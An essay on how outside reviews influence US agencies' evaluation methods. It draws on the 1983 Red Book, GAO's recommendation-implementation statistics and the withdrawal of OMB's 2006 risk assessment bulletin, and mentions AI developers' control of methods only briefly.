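# Whether outside review changes how government agencies evaluate, and what that implies for AI evaluation

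## What an outside review of an agency's methods is

In an outside review, people who do not work for a government agency examine the methods it uses to estimate or judge things that nobody can observe directly. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates how many people a chemical will harm, and the Department of Homeland Security estimates how likely terrorists are to use a particular pathogen. Forensic laboratories judge whether a bullet came from a particular gun, and most agencies eventually have to judge whether their own programmes work. The reviewers are typically a panel of experts, who receive a written question and its limits (the charge), study how the agency works, and sign a report with recommendations, which the agency is usually free to accept or ignore.

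Methods deserve this attention because staff reuse them. When a National Research Council committee wrote *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), more than 70,000 chemicals were in commercial use, and the EPA had about 3,500 under some kind of active consideration. Researchers had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents with cancer in humans. For almost everything else, a risk assessment (an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be) had to rest on inference, often from animals on high doses to people on low ones. An assessor who misreads one animal study gets one chemical wrong, but if the agency's standard formula for getting from high doses to low ones is off by a factor of ten, every assessment that uses it is off by that factor in the same direction. Comparing the assessments with each other won't reveal the error, because they all share it.

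Science alone can't always determine which formula is right. The 1983 committee pointed out that where data are lacking, assessors choose among several possible inferences, and that this choice can rest partly on policy. So a panel that criticises a method may also be criticising a policy choice, and an agency can dispute the criticism in good faith.

### Four kinds of reviewer

The best-known reviewers are committees of the National Academies, the private US bodies of scientists that published their studies under the name National Research Council until 2015. Committee members are unpaid. By the National Academies' own account, federal agencies are their main sponsors, but a sponsor has no control over a study once the task and budget are final. The sponsor has some control earlier, because staff and board members work out the questions, duration and cost with it before a committee is selected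 (National Academies, 2016). The Academies then appoint the members provisionally, and the public has 20 days to comment on the choice (National Academies, *Provide Comments on a Project*). Experts who are anonymous to the committee review the draft report, and the Academies may not release it to the sponsor until that review is over (National Academies, *principles and practices that guide our work*).

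The finished report is not binding, but the law limits when agencies can use it. According to a legal guide to the *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, agencies may not use an Academies committee's advice unless the committee met certain requirements.

That act, which dates from 1972, mainly governs a different kind of reviewer, the advisory committee, which often advises an agency for years. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 committees under the act in the 2023 fiscal year, including short-lived task forces. Statutes required 58 per cent of all the committees, and 264 were at the Department of Health and Human Services. An agency that sets up a committee on its own authority also selects the members, but it must file a plan for balancing their points of view. Under the U.S. Code (2024), the committees are "advisory only" and officials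 make the decisions. For committees that advise the president, the Code adds a mild duty to reply, a rule that the recipient must answer recommendations in writing. Within a year of a public report, the president or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction.

Auditors also review agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Inspectors general each audit a single agency from a protected position inside it, so they are outsiders only in a loose sense. With the Senate's consent, the president appoints the head of GAO to a fifteen-year term and also appoints the inspectors general of the large departments. The heads of many smaller agencies appoint their own inspectors general. Auditors have a legal right to see an agency's records, which other reviewers usually lack, but they cannot order the agency to change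 a method.

Presidents, Congress and cabinet secretaries also set up one-off commissions to deal with a single issue, and fill them with people from industry, labour, government and the universities. Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who studied how officials use evaluations, said in a 1987 address that politicians can embrace a commission's report without fear of major opposition because its members have already fought out their differences (Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*). A commission's power comes mostly from that agreement. Like an Academies committee, it normally disbands after reporting, so somebody else has to find out later what became of its advice.

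The type of reviewer is a poor guide to what the reviewer does. Wagner (2013), in *Science in Regulation*, looked at five regulatory programmes at the EPA, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some outside reviewers worked with agency staff over several rounds, while others gave a single technical verdict. Some joined early and others only at the end. Wagner considered outside reviewers vital to the use of science in regulation but thought researchers understood very little about them.

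### From the charge to a changed assessment

Advice from an outside review goes through several steps before it changes an agency's methods, most of them after the panel has finished its work. A sponsor and a reviewing body agree on the charge, and the reviewing body picks a panel, which gathers evidence, argues and writes its report. The agency's leaders may or may not reply. Staff turn the recommendations that the leaders accept into guidance, the written instructions on which data to use and what to assume when data are missing. Assessors apply the guidance to the next chemical or the next threat. Finally, somebody checks whether the agency followed the advice, ideally through a repeat review by later outsiders.

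An agency that "adopted the advice" may have accepted it in words, written it into guidance, used it in actual assessments, or kept it after the agency's leaders changed. A recommendation can reach one of these four stages of adoption and not the next, because each depends on different people and takes a different amount of work. An administrator can accept a recommendation with a letter, but staff need a long time to draft guidance. Guidance also varies in force. The National Research Council found in 1983 that some agencies issued their guidelines as formal regulations while others used looser means, and that some guidelines gave assessors far more room to depart from them than others did. An assessor with a deadline, little data and permission to depart from the guidelines may well do whatever the office did last time.

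Even after guidelines are officially adopted, they may not last. In the late 1970s several agencies jointly wrote guidelines for assessing carcinogens, and the President's Regulatory Council adopted them in 1979. By 1983 the National Research Council's committee was already describing them as short-lived. This is also why implementation rates are hard to interpret. An implementation rate is the share of recommendations that an agency or auditor records as carried out by a stated date, and readers need to know which stage "carried out" refers to.

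### The Red Book and its reception

Risk assessors know the 1983 report simply as the Red Book. Congress ordered it after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid for it. The committee's fourteen members, who included academics, company scientists and a trade union official, worked from October 1981 to January 1983. They were asked whether to separate risk assessment from policymaking, whether a single organisation could assess risks for all the regulators, and whether all the regulators could share uniform guidelines. These were questions about institutions, and the committee's task did not include the scientific disputes themselves.

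The committee rejected the reorganisations. It saw no clear advantage in any one administrative structure, and it thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganising would not fix. It wanted each agency to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it (risk management), and to support that distinction with written assessments and independent scientific review. It also wanted all federal agencies to follow one set of guidelines for drawing inferences from incomplete data, and asked Congress to create a permanent expert board to draft and revise them.

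According to *Key Elements for Judging the Quality of a Risk Assessment* (Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco, 2016), the EPA, under its administrator William Ruckelshaus, took up the report most vigorously, although the FDA had paid for it. The paper credits the EPA with carrying out all the recommendations on procedure. The common guidelines for all agencies never came about, but from the mid-1980s through the 1990s the EPA wrote its own on cancer, mutagenicity, reproductive and developmental toxicity, neurotoxicity, chemical mixtures and ecological effects.

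The most likely explanation is that a single administrator could order the procedural changes, whereas common guidelines required several agencies with different statutes and habits to each give up some discretion, which nobody at the EPA could order them to do.

Even the claim about procedure depends on how one counts. Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco include joint assessments by agencies that regulate the same chemical among the procedural recommendations, but they concede that there are only a few examples of the EPA collaborating in this way. One reader could count that recommendation as carried out, and another could count it as barely begun.

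Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco think the faults that critics find in risk assessments generally come from a failure to apply guidance and outside recommendations consistently and openly, not from a lack of guidance. This is the judgement of two experienced consultants, who read expert panels' reports to compile a checklist of good practice but did not audit a sample of assessments. The National Research Council's reports fit this view, since its committees took up uncertainty, and the default assumptions that stand in for missing data, in 1994 and again in 2009. Some of that repetition must reflect new science rather than neglect, so the EPA's later reforms of its chemical assessments are a better test.

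### Whether the report caused the change

An agency that does exactly what a panel recommended may have been going to do so anyway. In the Red Book, for example, the National Research Council noted that most of the federal agencies responsible for toxic chemicals had spent two decades trying to develop the kind of guidelines it recommended. The EPA's guidelines of the 1980s continued work that had begun before the report.

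An agency can also influence the panel that reviews it. The committee thanked the director of the EPA's health and environmental assessment office, and officials from the FDA and two other regulators, for information. A panel that didn't talk to the agencies would write a worse report, but one that listens to an agency's staff may end up recommending what the staff already want. In that case, the staff's wishes contributed to both the recommendation and the later change, and it's hard to say how much the panel added. It may still have added something, for instance by helping the staff win an argument with their superiors.

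Comparing agencies helps a little in judging whether a review caused a change. The Red Book gave the same advice to all the main regulators of chronic health hazards, and they responded differently. So the report was not enough by itself, and something about the EPA, perhaps its administrator, made a difference. Dates also help, because if an agency's plan is older than the panel's charge, that is evidence against crediting the panel. The most persuasive evidence is probably a reversal, where an agency defends a method, a panel criticises it, and the agency then gives it up to its own disadvantage. Without a reversal, evidence that an agency adopted a change after a review falls well short of showing that the review caused it.

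### Direct use and slow influence

A review can have an effect even if the agency carries out none of its recommendations. Officials sometimes read a finding and act on it, but by Weiss's account this direct use is not the usual way that advice matters. Research had found that the results of a single study rarely influence the direction of the programme it examined. In large programmes many groups bargain, and decisions often build up from small steps that nobody recognised as decisions at the time, whereas evaluators tended to picture one decision-maker who would listen and act. People inside a programme are also comfortable with it as it is. Weiss observed that the major users of an evaluation were often people at higher levels or other sites, or people planning something similar. The Red Book, which the FDA paid for and the EPA used, is a mild example.

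Yet officials also told researchers that ideas from evaluation influenced them. Weiss and others used the word "enlightenment" for the way findings spread through staff, commissions, newspapers and interest groups until they change what people take for granted. The Red Book had a lot of this kind of influence. It divided risk assessment into four phases: identifying a hazard, relating dose to response, estimating exposure, and describing the resulting risk and its uncertainties. Thirty-three years later, Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco could sort assessments by how many of these phases they covered without needing to argue for the division.

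The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out Weiss's classification of how officials use research, which includes direct, conceptual, tactical (citing evidence to support or attack a proposal) and imposed use (applying it because a rule says so). Other scholars add symbolic use, in which an organisation collects information it doesn't intend to take seriously, sometimes to delay action. An agency can commission an outside review for that purpose. The 2012 committee warned that these categories are hard to apply to real cases, partly because officials probably can't say precisely how they used what they read.

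That makes slow influence easy to claim and hard to refute. Almost any later change is compatible with it, and a panel whose advice was ignored can always say it changed how people think about the problem. Weiss's examples also come mostly from social programmes such as job training, schooling and welfare, which often have no single text for a reviewer to change. A method of risk assessment usually does have such a text, the agency's guidance. Direct use should therefore be easier to find in reviews of method than in Weiss's cases, and its absence should be stronger evidence that a review had little influence.

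Slow influence does not always improve matters either. Weiss warned in 1979, in a passage that the National Research Council quotes, that ideas can reach officials in oversimplified or wrong form, and that the result may resemble "endarkenment". The Red Book's best-known idea could be distorted in this way. The committee wanted agencies to distinguish assessment from management in their reasoning, but it advised against moving the two into separate organisations. An official who remembers only that they should be kept apart could end up creating those separate organisations.

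## How adoption is counted and what the counts show

Slow influence is hard to count, but an auditor can check whether an agency carried out a particular recommendation. GAO does this for its own recommendations and publishes the results every year. Those recommendations cover subjects from warships to student loans, and only a small share concern how agencies assess risks or measure results, so the figures should be used with some care when judging outside review of methods.

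### How GAO decides that an agency has acted

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,833 new recommendations that year. Each one starts as "open". In public listings such as its *Homeland Security* page, GAO puts a standard note beside a new recommendation, saying that it will provide an update once it has confirmed what the agency did.

GAO staff check each open recommendation at least once a year. They may interview agency officials, ask for documents, look in the agency's databases or get information from its inspector general. They must verify and document what the agency reports. A senior executive on the team and GAO's quality-assurance office then review any decision to record a recommendation as implemented. If an agency has done only part of what GAO asked, the recommendation doesn't count as implemented, which is why GAO calls its figures conservative.

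GAO can also close a recommendation that an agency has not implemented. According to GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025), this happens when the agency has not satisfied the recommendation's intent, but time or circumstances have made the recommendation no longer valid. For instance, the agency may have ended the programme concerned.

GAO therefore judges whether agencies followed its own advice. It also has a stake in the result, because it reports the implementation rate to Congress as one measure of its performance, with a target of 80 per cent.

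### The headline rate

The published rate is the share of one year's recommendations that agencies implement within a fixed period. The 2025 rate was 77 per cent, which is the share of recommendations from fiscal year 2020 that agencies had implemented by the end of fiscal year 2025.

Before 2025, GAO measured implementation after four years instead of five. It reported four-year rates of 77, 76, 77, 75 and 70 per cent for the years 2020 to 2024. The four-year rate for 2024 and the five-year rate for 2025 both cover recommendations made in fiscal year 2020. Agencies had implemented 70 per cent of them after four years and 77 per cent after five, so the rise reflects an extra year of work on the same recommendations, not a recovery from a bad year.

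GAO says it made the change because government problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies, which slows implementation. In its past data, the rate rose by an average of four percentage points in the fifth year, so it had expected 74 per cent for the 2020 recommendations, and the actual rate was higher. But the last two four-year rates, which are directly comparable, fell from 75 to 70 per cent. Finding out whether that decline continued would require a four-year rate for the 2021 recommendations.

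### Differences between agencies

Every year GAO writes to the heads of most large agencies about the recommendations it considers most urgent. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for the Department of Defense repeats the government-wide rate of 77 per cent and gives the department's rate as 67 per cent. The 2026 figures for Homeland Security, Energy and NASA come from GAO's letter to each agency. Legis1, a website that covers Congress, summarised the figures for Veterans Affairs.

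| Agency | Implemented after five years | Open recommendations, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 88% | 217 |
| Homeland Security | 86% | 507 |
| Energy | 73% | 270 |
| NASA | 72% | 46 |
| Defense | 67% | 1,567 |

The number of open recommendations is a poor guide to how responsive an agency is, because it depends heavily on the agency's size and how often GAO audits it. Homeland Security has eleven times as many open recommendations as NASA but a much higher adoption rate.

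Defense's adoption rate has fallen. In 2024, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* for the department gave a four-year rate of 69 per cent. The later set of recommendations reached only 67 per cent after five years, so comparing the two figures understates the decline.

The 21-point gap between Veterans Affairs and Defense is harder to interpret. Defense may be less willing to act, or GAO may ask it to do harder things. The priorities in the 2026 letter include writing a detailed risk plan for replacing the country's land-based nuclear missiles and fixing long-standing accounting weaknesses that have kept the department from ever getting a clean audit opinion. Nobody adjusts the rates for difficulty, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

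Agencies' records on priority recommendations look much worse than their overall rates. Veterans Affairs, which has the highest overall rate in the table, implemented two of 29 in the year to May 2026, according to Legis1. The Internal Revenue Service implemented one of 26 between September 2025 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for that agency. Defense implemented 17 of 79 in a little over a year.

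These figures are not comparable with the five-year rates, so the difference between them does not show that agencies carry out trivial recommendations and skip important ones. A priority list contains only recommendations that are still open, which excludes anything the agency did quickly, and the period is about one year instead of five. Testing whether agencies skip the important ones would require following every recommendation from the day GAO gave it priority status.

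Priority lists can also shrink without an agency implementing any recommendations. The Defense list fell from 79 recommendations to 53. The department implemented 17, while GAO withdrew priority status from another 16 and added seven. The list for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, fell from 14 to six. GAO recorded one recommendation as implemented, withdrew priority status from eight and added one.

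### One record, several rates

The same office shows how much the adoption rate depends on which recommendations are in the denominator. GAO (2025) counted 122 recommendations to the Director of National Intelligence between July 2011 and September 2025. The office had implemented 72 of them, GAO had closed six for other reasons, and 44 were still open.

The office has so far implemented 72 of GAO's 122 recommendations, or 59 per cent. This rate understates an office's progress when many of the recommendations are new. GAO had made 14 more recommendations than a year earlier, and if the office had not yet implemented any of those, its rate on the other 108 would be 67 per cent.

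Of the 78 closed recommendations, the office implemented 72, or 92 per cent. This rate can make a slow office look better than it is, because it leaves out any recommendation that GAO keeps open, even one the office has ignored for ten years. The share of all 122 recommendations that the office will eventually implement lies between 59 per cent, if it implements no more, and 95 per cent, if it implements all 44 that remain open.

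The two rates can move in opposite directions. In GAO (2023), the office had fully implemented 35 of 98 recommendations. A year later, GAO (2024) counted 108 recommendations, of which the office had implemented 63 and 45 were open. The office had therefore implemented 28 recommendations in about twelve months, a surge that neither of the later rates shows. In the following year it implemented nine more, and GAO closed six for other reasons. The rate over all recommendations rose from 58 to 59 per cent, while the rate over closed recommendations fell from 100 to 92 per cent.

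For its work on duplication and cost savings, GAO uses yet another denominator, the total number of suggestions made since 2011. GAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 1,460 of 2,049 suggestions as fully addressed by Congress and the agencies, or 71 per cent. Of the 142 suggestions made to Congress, 83 were still open, so Congress had acted on about 42 per cent of the suggestions it received and the agencies on about 73 per cent of theirs. Congress's lower rate is a little surprising because GAO works for Congress, but passing a law takes far more agreement than changing an agency's procedures.

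The headline rate avoids most of these problems because it gives every recommendation about five years, but it ignores any adoption after that. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Department of Education set minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, and the department did so in October 2024. In October 2014 GAO recommended that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) include tax breaks in an inventory of federal programmes, which OMB did in January 2025. By then, both had long counted as failures in the statistics. Agencies therefore eventually adopt more than 77 per cent of GAO's recommendations, but they adopt some too late to help the borrowers or taxpayers they were meant for.

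### Old recommendations and disputes about closing them

A law requires agencies to list the public recommendations from GAO and their inspectors general that have gone unimplemented for a year or more. At the end of September 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 767, with 324 from GAO and 443 from its inspector general. The oldest dated from 2002. About 40 per cent had been open for at least five years, and 83 recommendations had been open for more than ten.

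HHS closed 188 recommendations from this backlog during the year, but another 191 passed the one-year mark and joined it. The backlog should therefore have grown from 782 to 785, which is also the sum of HHS's figures for its separate divisions. The published total is 767, which may be 18 too low.

The backlog of 767 leaves out every recommendation that HHS implemented promptly, so it isn't an implementation rate. It isn't a count of refusals either, because HHS describes about two thirds of the list as in progress. The remaining third is "awaiting disposition", a category that includes both recommendations HHS rejects and those for which it has sent the auditors an update and is waiting for a reply. HHS maintains that in many cases it has finished the work and the auditors should close the recommendation. It attributes the age of many others to the need for new laws, more money or drastic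 changes to programmes, and says that later policies have superseded some of them.

The Department of Energy disagrees with GAO more openly. In a list of recommendations that GAO considers open, the department marks many as "Closed". Two of them come from a GAO report on how well the department's performance evaluations assess the costs of the contractors that run its sites. The department says it completed the corrective actions in August 2019 and August 2020, but GAO still considered both recommendations open in October 2025. The department also closed a recommendation about the national oil reserve by its own management decision in 2018, but GAO never closed it.

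If agencies decided which recommendations counted as adopted, their adoption rates would be higher. At HHS, accepting the department's view of every disputed case would remove up to about 260 recommendations from the list. Neither side is neutral, but GAO's refusals to close a recommendation are somewhat credible because each one lowers a rate on which GAO itself is judged, while an agency loses nothing by declaring its own work complete. GAO is more likely to accept thin evidence that an agency has acted than to keep a recommendation open wrongly.

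### Counts that come closer to assessment methods

Two smaller counts are more directly about how agencies evaluate. The larger one covers the 114 recommendations GAO made between fiscal years 2012 and 2025 about a 2010 law on how agencies set goals, measure progress and publish the results. By July 2025, agencies and OMB had implemented 94, GAO had closed two without implementation, and 18 were open. The implemented recommendations were 82 per cent of the total and 98 per cent of the 96 that had been closed.

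All 18 open recommendations were addressed to OMB, which coordinates the system. Individual agencies had implemented 51 of their 53 recommendations, while OMB had implemented 43 of its 61. Fifteen of the 18 concern problems that cut across agencies, such as the inventory of all federal programmes. The Red Book's advice also stalled where several agencies had to act together. This similarity is limited evidence of a pattern, since OMB's job is to coordinate agencies and most advice to it would probably concern cross-agency problems anyway.

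These recommendations also relate only loosely to method. Many concern whether an agency publishes its results on time or has defined its targets. A panel that says a dose-response model is wrong is asking the agency to change its method, which the agency may have scientific reasons to resist.

The second count is small but more relevant. In 2019 and 2023, GAO made eight recommendations on how Homeland Security reports its measures of border security, including that it assess its statistical model. The department agreed with the recommendations but had implemented only two by May 2026, according to HSToday, a trade publication that reprinted GAO's summary. By comparison, the department implemented 86 per cent of GAO's recommendations overall.

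Eight recommendations are too few to establish that advice on methods is adopted less often than other advice, especially as some of these were less than three years old. They do illustrate how much accepting advice can differ from carrying it out. Homeland Security said it accepted the recommendations, but at least two and a half years later it had carried out a quarter of them.

Agencies sometimes put advice on methods into practice. In 2021 GAO reported that the Department of Labor had not comprehensively assessed the risk of fraud in unemployment insurance, and recommended that it do so. By fiscal year 2025, GAO had confirmed that the department had estimated the likelihood and impact of different types of fraud, decided how much risk it would tolerate, and examined its existing controls. GAO chose this case for its annual report as an example of success, so it does not show how often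 agencies follow such advice.

### What an implemented recommendation rests on

A recommendation can count as "implemented" at different stages, depending on what it asked for. In 2020 GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide to a disaster grant programme did not explain how to report suspected fraud. The agency added the information and made the new version available in January 2025, which was all GAO had asked it to do. GAO says only that the change "should help", not whether anyone reported more fraud afterwards. It traced the effect of its advice further for pandemic loans. After GAO recommended better oversight, the Small Business Administration introduced new checks, and in July 2025 GAO found that these had saved $16.6 billion by stopping ineligible or fraudulent loans.

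In April 2023, GAO made two recommendations to OMB about progress reports on goals that several agencies share. One asked OMB to publish updates every quarter, and GAO closed it after finding that OMB had consistently done so for a year. The other asked OMB to report on progress at the end of each four-year period, and GAO closed it in April 2025 because a 2024 law now required such a report. The statistics count both as implemented, although GAO closed only the first on the basis of what OMB had done.

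GAO does not always close a recommendation when a new law addresses it. The same 2024 law set a deadline for publishing the next goals, which was consistent with another of GAO's recommendations, but GAO left that recommendation open and continued to monitor it. GAO may have treated this one differently because its wording asked OMB to develop guidance and procedures. The overall rate does not show such distinctions.

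The count is weakest on whether changes last. GAO's published monitoring concentrates on open recommendations, so if an agency implements a change, gets credit for it and drops it three years later, the change may well still be recorded as a success. OMB's quarterly updates may be an example. GAO checked them from April 2023 to April 2024, under an administration that left office in January 2025 and whose goals ended with it. The check is good evidence that OMB used the recommended practice, but it doesn't show whether the practice would survive a change of leaders.

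### Easy advice and feasible advice

The rate counts every recommendation equally. The addition to the disaster grant guide counts as much as a 2019 recommendation that the Department of Energy base its radioactive waste clean-up on risk, which GAO expects to have saved about $5 billion at a single site. An agency that made nine recommended wording changes but refused to replace a faulty model would have an adoption rate of 90 per cent.

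GAO's estimates of money saved suggest that a few recommendations produce much of the value. It claimed $62.7 billion in financial benefits for 2025, more than a quarter of which came from controls on pandemic loans. If so, the share of recommendations that agencies implement could rise while the value of what they implement falls. Weighting recommendations by money saved wouldn't solve this problem for reviews of method, because a better estimate of cancer risk may save lives but cost the agency money.

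The rate also depends on what GAO chooses to recommend. Its policy is to try to make recommendations specific, feasible and cost-effective, and to address them to someone with the authority to act. That is good practice, but it excludes from the count much of the advice that agencies would find hardest to follow. An auditor with a target of 80 per cent also has a reason to learn what agencies will accept. The long backlogs at HHS and Defense suggest that GAO still gives plenty of unwelcome advice, so this pressure can't have been overwhelming. Its strength can't be judged from the rates, because they don't include recommendations that GAO never made.

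Expert panels often work differently. The Red Book committee, for example, asked for common guidelines that no single agency could deliver. A panel may think such advice is right and worth giving even if agencies are unlikely to adopt it. GAO's 77 per cent is therefore a bad estimate of how often agencies adopt panels' advice on evaluation methods. If anything, I expect panels' rate to be lower.

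### Agreement and influence

GAO's procedures account for the possibility that an agency would have carried out a recommendation anyway. To record a recommendation as implemented, staff must verify what the agency did. To claim a benefit from it, they must also document a cause-and-effect relationship between GAO's work and the benefit, which an independent member of staff then checks. GAO recorded 1,295 non-financial benefits on this basis in 2025, and it thinks the true number is higher because it can't always document the link. Still, GAO is judging its own influence, and an agency's staff might give a different account.

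The FDA's advisory committees raise the same problem in a simpler form. They vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so it is easy to calculate how often the FDA's decisions match their votes. Suppose the committees vote on 100 drugs, and the evidence for 80 of them is so clear that any competent reader would reach the same conclusion. The FDA would match the committees on those 80 even if it ignored every vote. If it also happened to match them on half of the 20 difficult ones, the rate of agreement would be 90 per cent, even though the votes had no influence.

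Only difficult cases can reveal a committee's influence, and only if there is a record of what the FDA's staff thought before the vote. If a committee votes against the staff's view and the FDA then sides with the committee, that is reasonable evidence that the vote mattered. A low rate of agreement would not prove that committees are powerless, because the FDA might approve a drug that a committee opposed but restrict its use because of the dangers the committee pointed out. A simple comparison of votes with decisions would count that as ignored advice.

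## Who chooses the reviewers, sets the question and opens the files

A panel can only influence an agency if it is free to disagree, and much of that freedom depends on decisions made before the panel first meets. These include who requests the review, who pays for it, who picks the members, who sets the question and who decides which documents the members will see. It also matters who controls the text of the final report. An agency that does all of this itself can get an answer it likes without telling any reviewer what to write.

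In 2006 the White House budget office, OMB, asked for an outside review of its plan for risk assessment. The panel told OMB to withdraw the plan, and it did. Each step is well documented.

### The bulletin, the sponsors and the panel

The Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006) was a draft of technical guidance for risk assessments across the federal government. According to *OMB and Risk Assessment* (Copeland, 2008), a history written for Congress, it contained six standards for all assessments, a seventh for those supporting rules with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year, and nine extra standards for "influential" assessments. The bulletin was worded as a set of requirements, but agency heads could waive parts of it and nobody could enforce it in court.

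According to Government Executive's *Research group finds flaws in proposed risk analysis guidelines* (2007), the bulletin would have made agencies focus less on cautious projections and high-risk groups and more on "central" scenarios that apply to more people. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the bulletin but suggested several improvements and thought it a significant weakness that courts couldn't enforce it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted it withdrawn.

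OMB asked the National Research Council to review the draft, but OMB is not listed among the sponsors who paid for the review. The seven sponsors were the EPA, NASA and the departments of Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Labor, and Health and Human Services. The bulletin would have bound all seven, so they had some reason to hope for a critical report. But they disagreed about the bulletin. At the panel's public meeting in May 2006, a Defense representative supported it, while an FDA official warned that it would delay safety warnings. He said that 92 of the 109 safety alerts the FDA issued in 2005 would have counted as risk assessments.

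The National Research Council chose the panel. Thirteen of the eighteen members worked at universities, and the others included a California state regulator and a consultant. One of the thirteen, the law professor Sally Katzen, had run OMB's regulatory office under President Clinton. In 1995 she had sent agencies an earlier and much looser set of principles for risk analysis. So she knew from experience what such an office can and can't make agencies do, but she also had a personal connection to the 1995 principles, which were the main alternative.

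### The charge, the files and the final text

The National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) records that the reviewers were asked whether the bulletin would meet OMB's stated aim of improving the technical quality and objectivity of risk assessments. They were also asked how the bulletin would affect agencies' work, what it left out, where it might not apply, and whether it made proper use of earlier expert reports.

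The word "whether" mattered a great deal. A panel asked only how to improve the bulletin would have listed improvements, even if its members thought the whole idea was wrong. This panel started out expecting to suggest changes but reluctantly concluded that the bulletin could not be rescued, and its charge allowed it to say so.

The charge influenced the answer in less obvious ways too. It had the panel compare the bulletin with earlier expert reports, many of them the National Research Council's own, so any departure from those reports could count as a fault. The panel held that OMB should fully explain any departure and base it on a consensus of scientists, which is a hard test for any new idea. The panel told OMB to issue general principles instead, but did not suggest any, because that was outside its charge.

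Access was easy because the bulletin was a public document. The panel heard from OMB staff, agencies, industry and environmental groups, and from John Graham, who had headed OMB's regulatory office when it issued the draft. It also sent written questions to fourteen federal bodies, and the National Research Council lists replies from eleven. The Department of Agriculture, which was helping to pay for the review, did not reply.

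The replies contained information that was missing from the bulletin. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission said that almost everything they produced would count as a risk assessment under OMB's definition, including the agency's budget and routine tests of toys and fireworks. Access is a much bigger problem when a company controls the method, as AI developers usually do, or when the method is secret. It was secret in Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment, and the review panel got important material late.

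Ten outside experts then read the draft report in confidence. Two more people, appointed by the National Research Council, made sure that the panel considered every comment, and the panel and the institution kept sole responsibility for the final text. This gave OMB and the agencies paying for the study no say in the wording, but it didn't rule out reviewers who had already been involved. Gilbert Omenn, one of the ten, had chaired a federal commission on risk in the 1990s. He had also told OMB in a public comment that the bulletin was too broad, and had given the panel a presentation. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small.

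### What the panel objected to

OMB defined a risk assessment as a document that puts together scientific information to determine whether a hazard exists or how large a risk is. The panel thought this far too broad because it included documents about a single phase of the four-phase process that assessors had called risk assessment since the Red Book. Several of the proposed standards made no sense for single-phase documents. For instance, a toxicity study can't give a range of risks if it doesn't consider how much of the substance people are exposed to.

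The most serious dispute was over "central" estimates. A central estimate summarises a distribution, so readers can't interpret it without knowing what is being distributed. Suppose a chemical harms one in ten children and no adults, and children make up a fifth of the population. The average risk is 2 per cent, which is too low for children and too high for adults, and the median person's risk is zero. An agency that led with either figure would hide the risk to the children who need protection.

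A second problem with central estimates arises in extrapolating from high doses to low ones. Several curves may fit the results of animal studies about equally well but diverge widely at the doses that people encounter, so the curve that fits best at high doses isn't necessarily the best guide to low ones. The National Research Council noted that several of its earlier committees had warned about this. It accepted that central estimates can be very useful within the range of the observed data, but the bulletin didn't specify whether it meant estimates within that range or beyond it.

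For influential assessments, OMB also wanted formal, numerical analyses of uncertainty. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants had professional standards for these analyses, but toxicologists had no comparable consensus. The panel feared that agencies told to produce ranges without an agreed method would produce meaningless ones. It pointed out that the National Research Council's own reports on perchlorate, arsenic and methylmercury lacked the kind of analysis OMB seemed to require.

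The bulletin neglected default assumptions. If an agency doesn't set these in advance, an assessor can choose them case by case to get the desired result. The bulletin also treated an effect as adverse only if it was clinically apparent, whereas health agencies often try to limit exposure before anyone becomes ill. It barely covered failures of dams, reactors and other engineered systems, although it was supposed to apply to the whole government.

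The objection that a curve fitted at high doses is unreliable at low ones is scientific, and OMB had no good answer to it. But the weight given to children or people with asthma is partly a policy choice. A supporter of the bulletin could have accepted all of the panel's statistics and still preferred to regulate for the typical person. The panel itself said that risk assessments can't be wholly objective, because some of their assumptions rest on policy or law.

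The panel was also surprised that OMB, which makes other agencies analyse the costs and benefits of major rules, had not done so for its own bulletin. OMB had not established how good the agencies' assessments already were, or what meeting the new standards would cost. The National Research Council traced many of the weaknesses in existing assessments to shortages of money and staff, which guidance does not fix. It thought the bulletin might, at best, slightly improve some assessments.

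### Withdrawal

In its January 2007 report, the panel unanimously called the bulletin "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that OMB withdraw it, study current practice, and then issue only goals and general principles. Agencies would write their own technical guidance, working together if they deal with similar hazards.

OMB shelved the bulletin almost at once but did not abandon it until September. *Senate Watching Carefully as Risk Guidelines Reemerge* (Kim, 2007), written for an advocacy group that had opposed the bulletin, reported signs of a revival in May. Susan Dudley, the new head of OMB's regulatory office, had told a reporter that the panel thought the bulletin was a good idea with some problems. Days later two senators, including the chair of the committee that oversees OMB, urged the office to drop it permanently.

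On 19 September OMB and the White House science office told agencies that the bulletin would not be issued. Their memorandum, *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (Dudley and Hays, 2007), restated the principles Katzen had sent out in 1995 and added references to newer guidance. Dudley told the press that the office was following the panel's recommendations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bush Drops Effort to Standardize Government Risk Assessments*.

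This is close to the strongest kind of evidence that a review mattered, because OMB wrote the bulletin, defended it before the panel, and then abandoned it. OMB might have backed down without a review, since the senators had made their opposition clear and the memorandum cites objections from other agencies and 79 public comments as well as the panel. But OMB shelved the bulletin within days of the report, and the senators based much of their letter on the flaws the panel had found. Dudley's remark in May also suggests that OMB still wanted some version of the bulletin.

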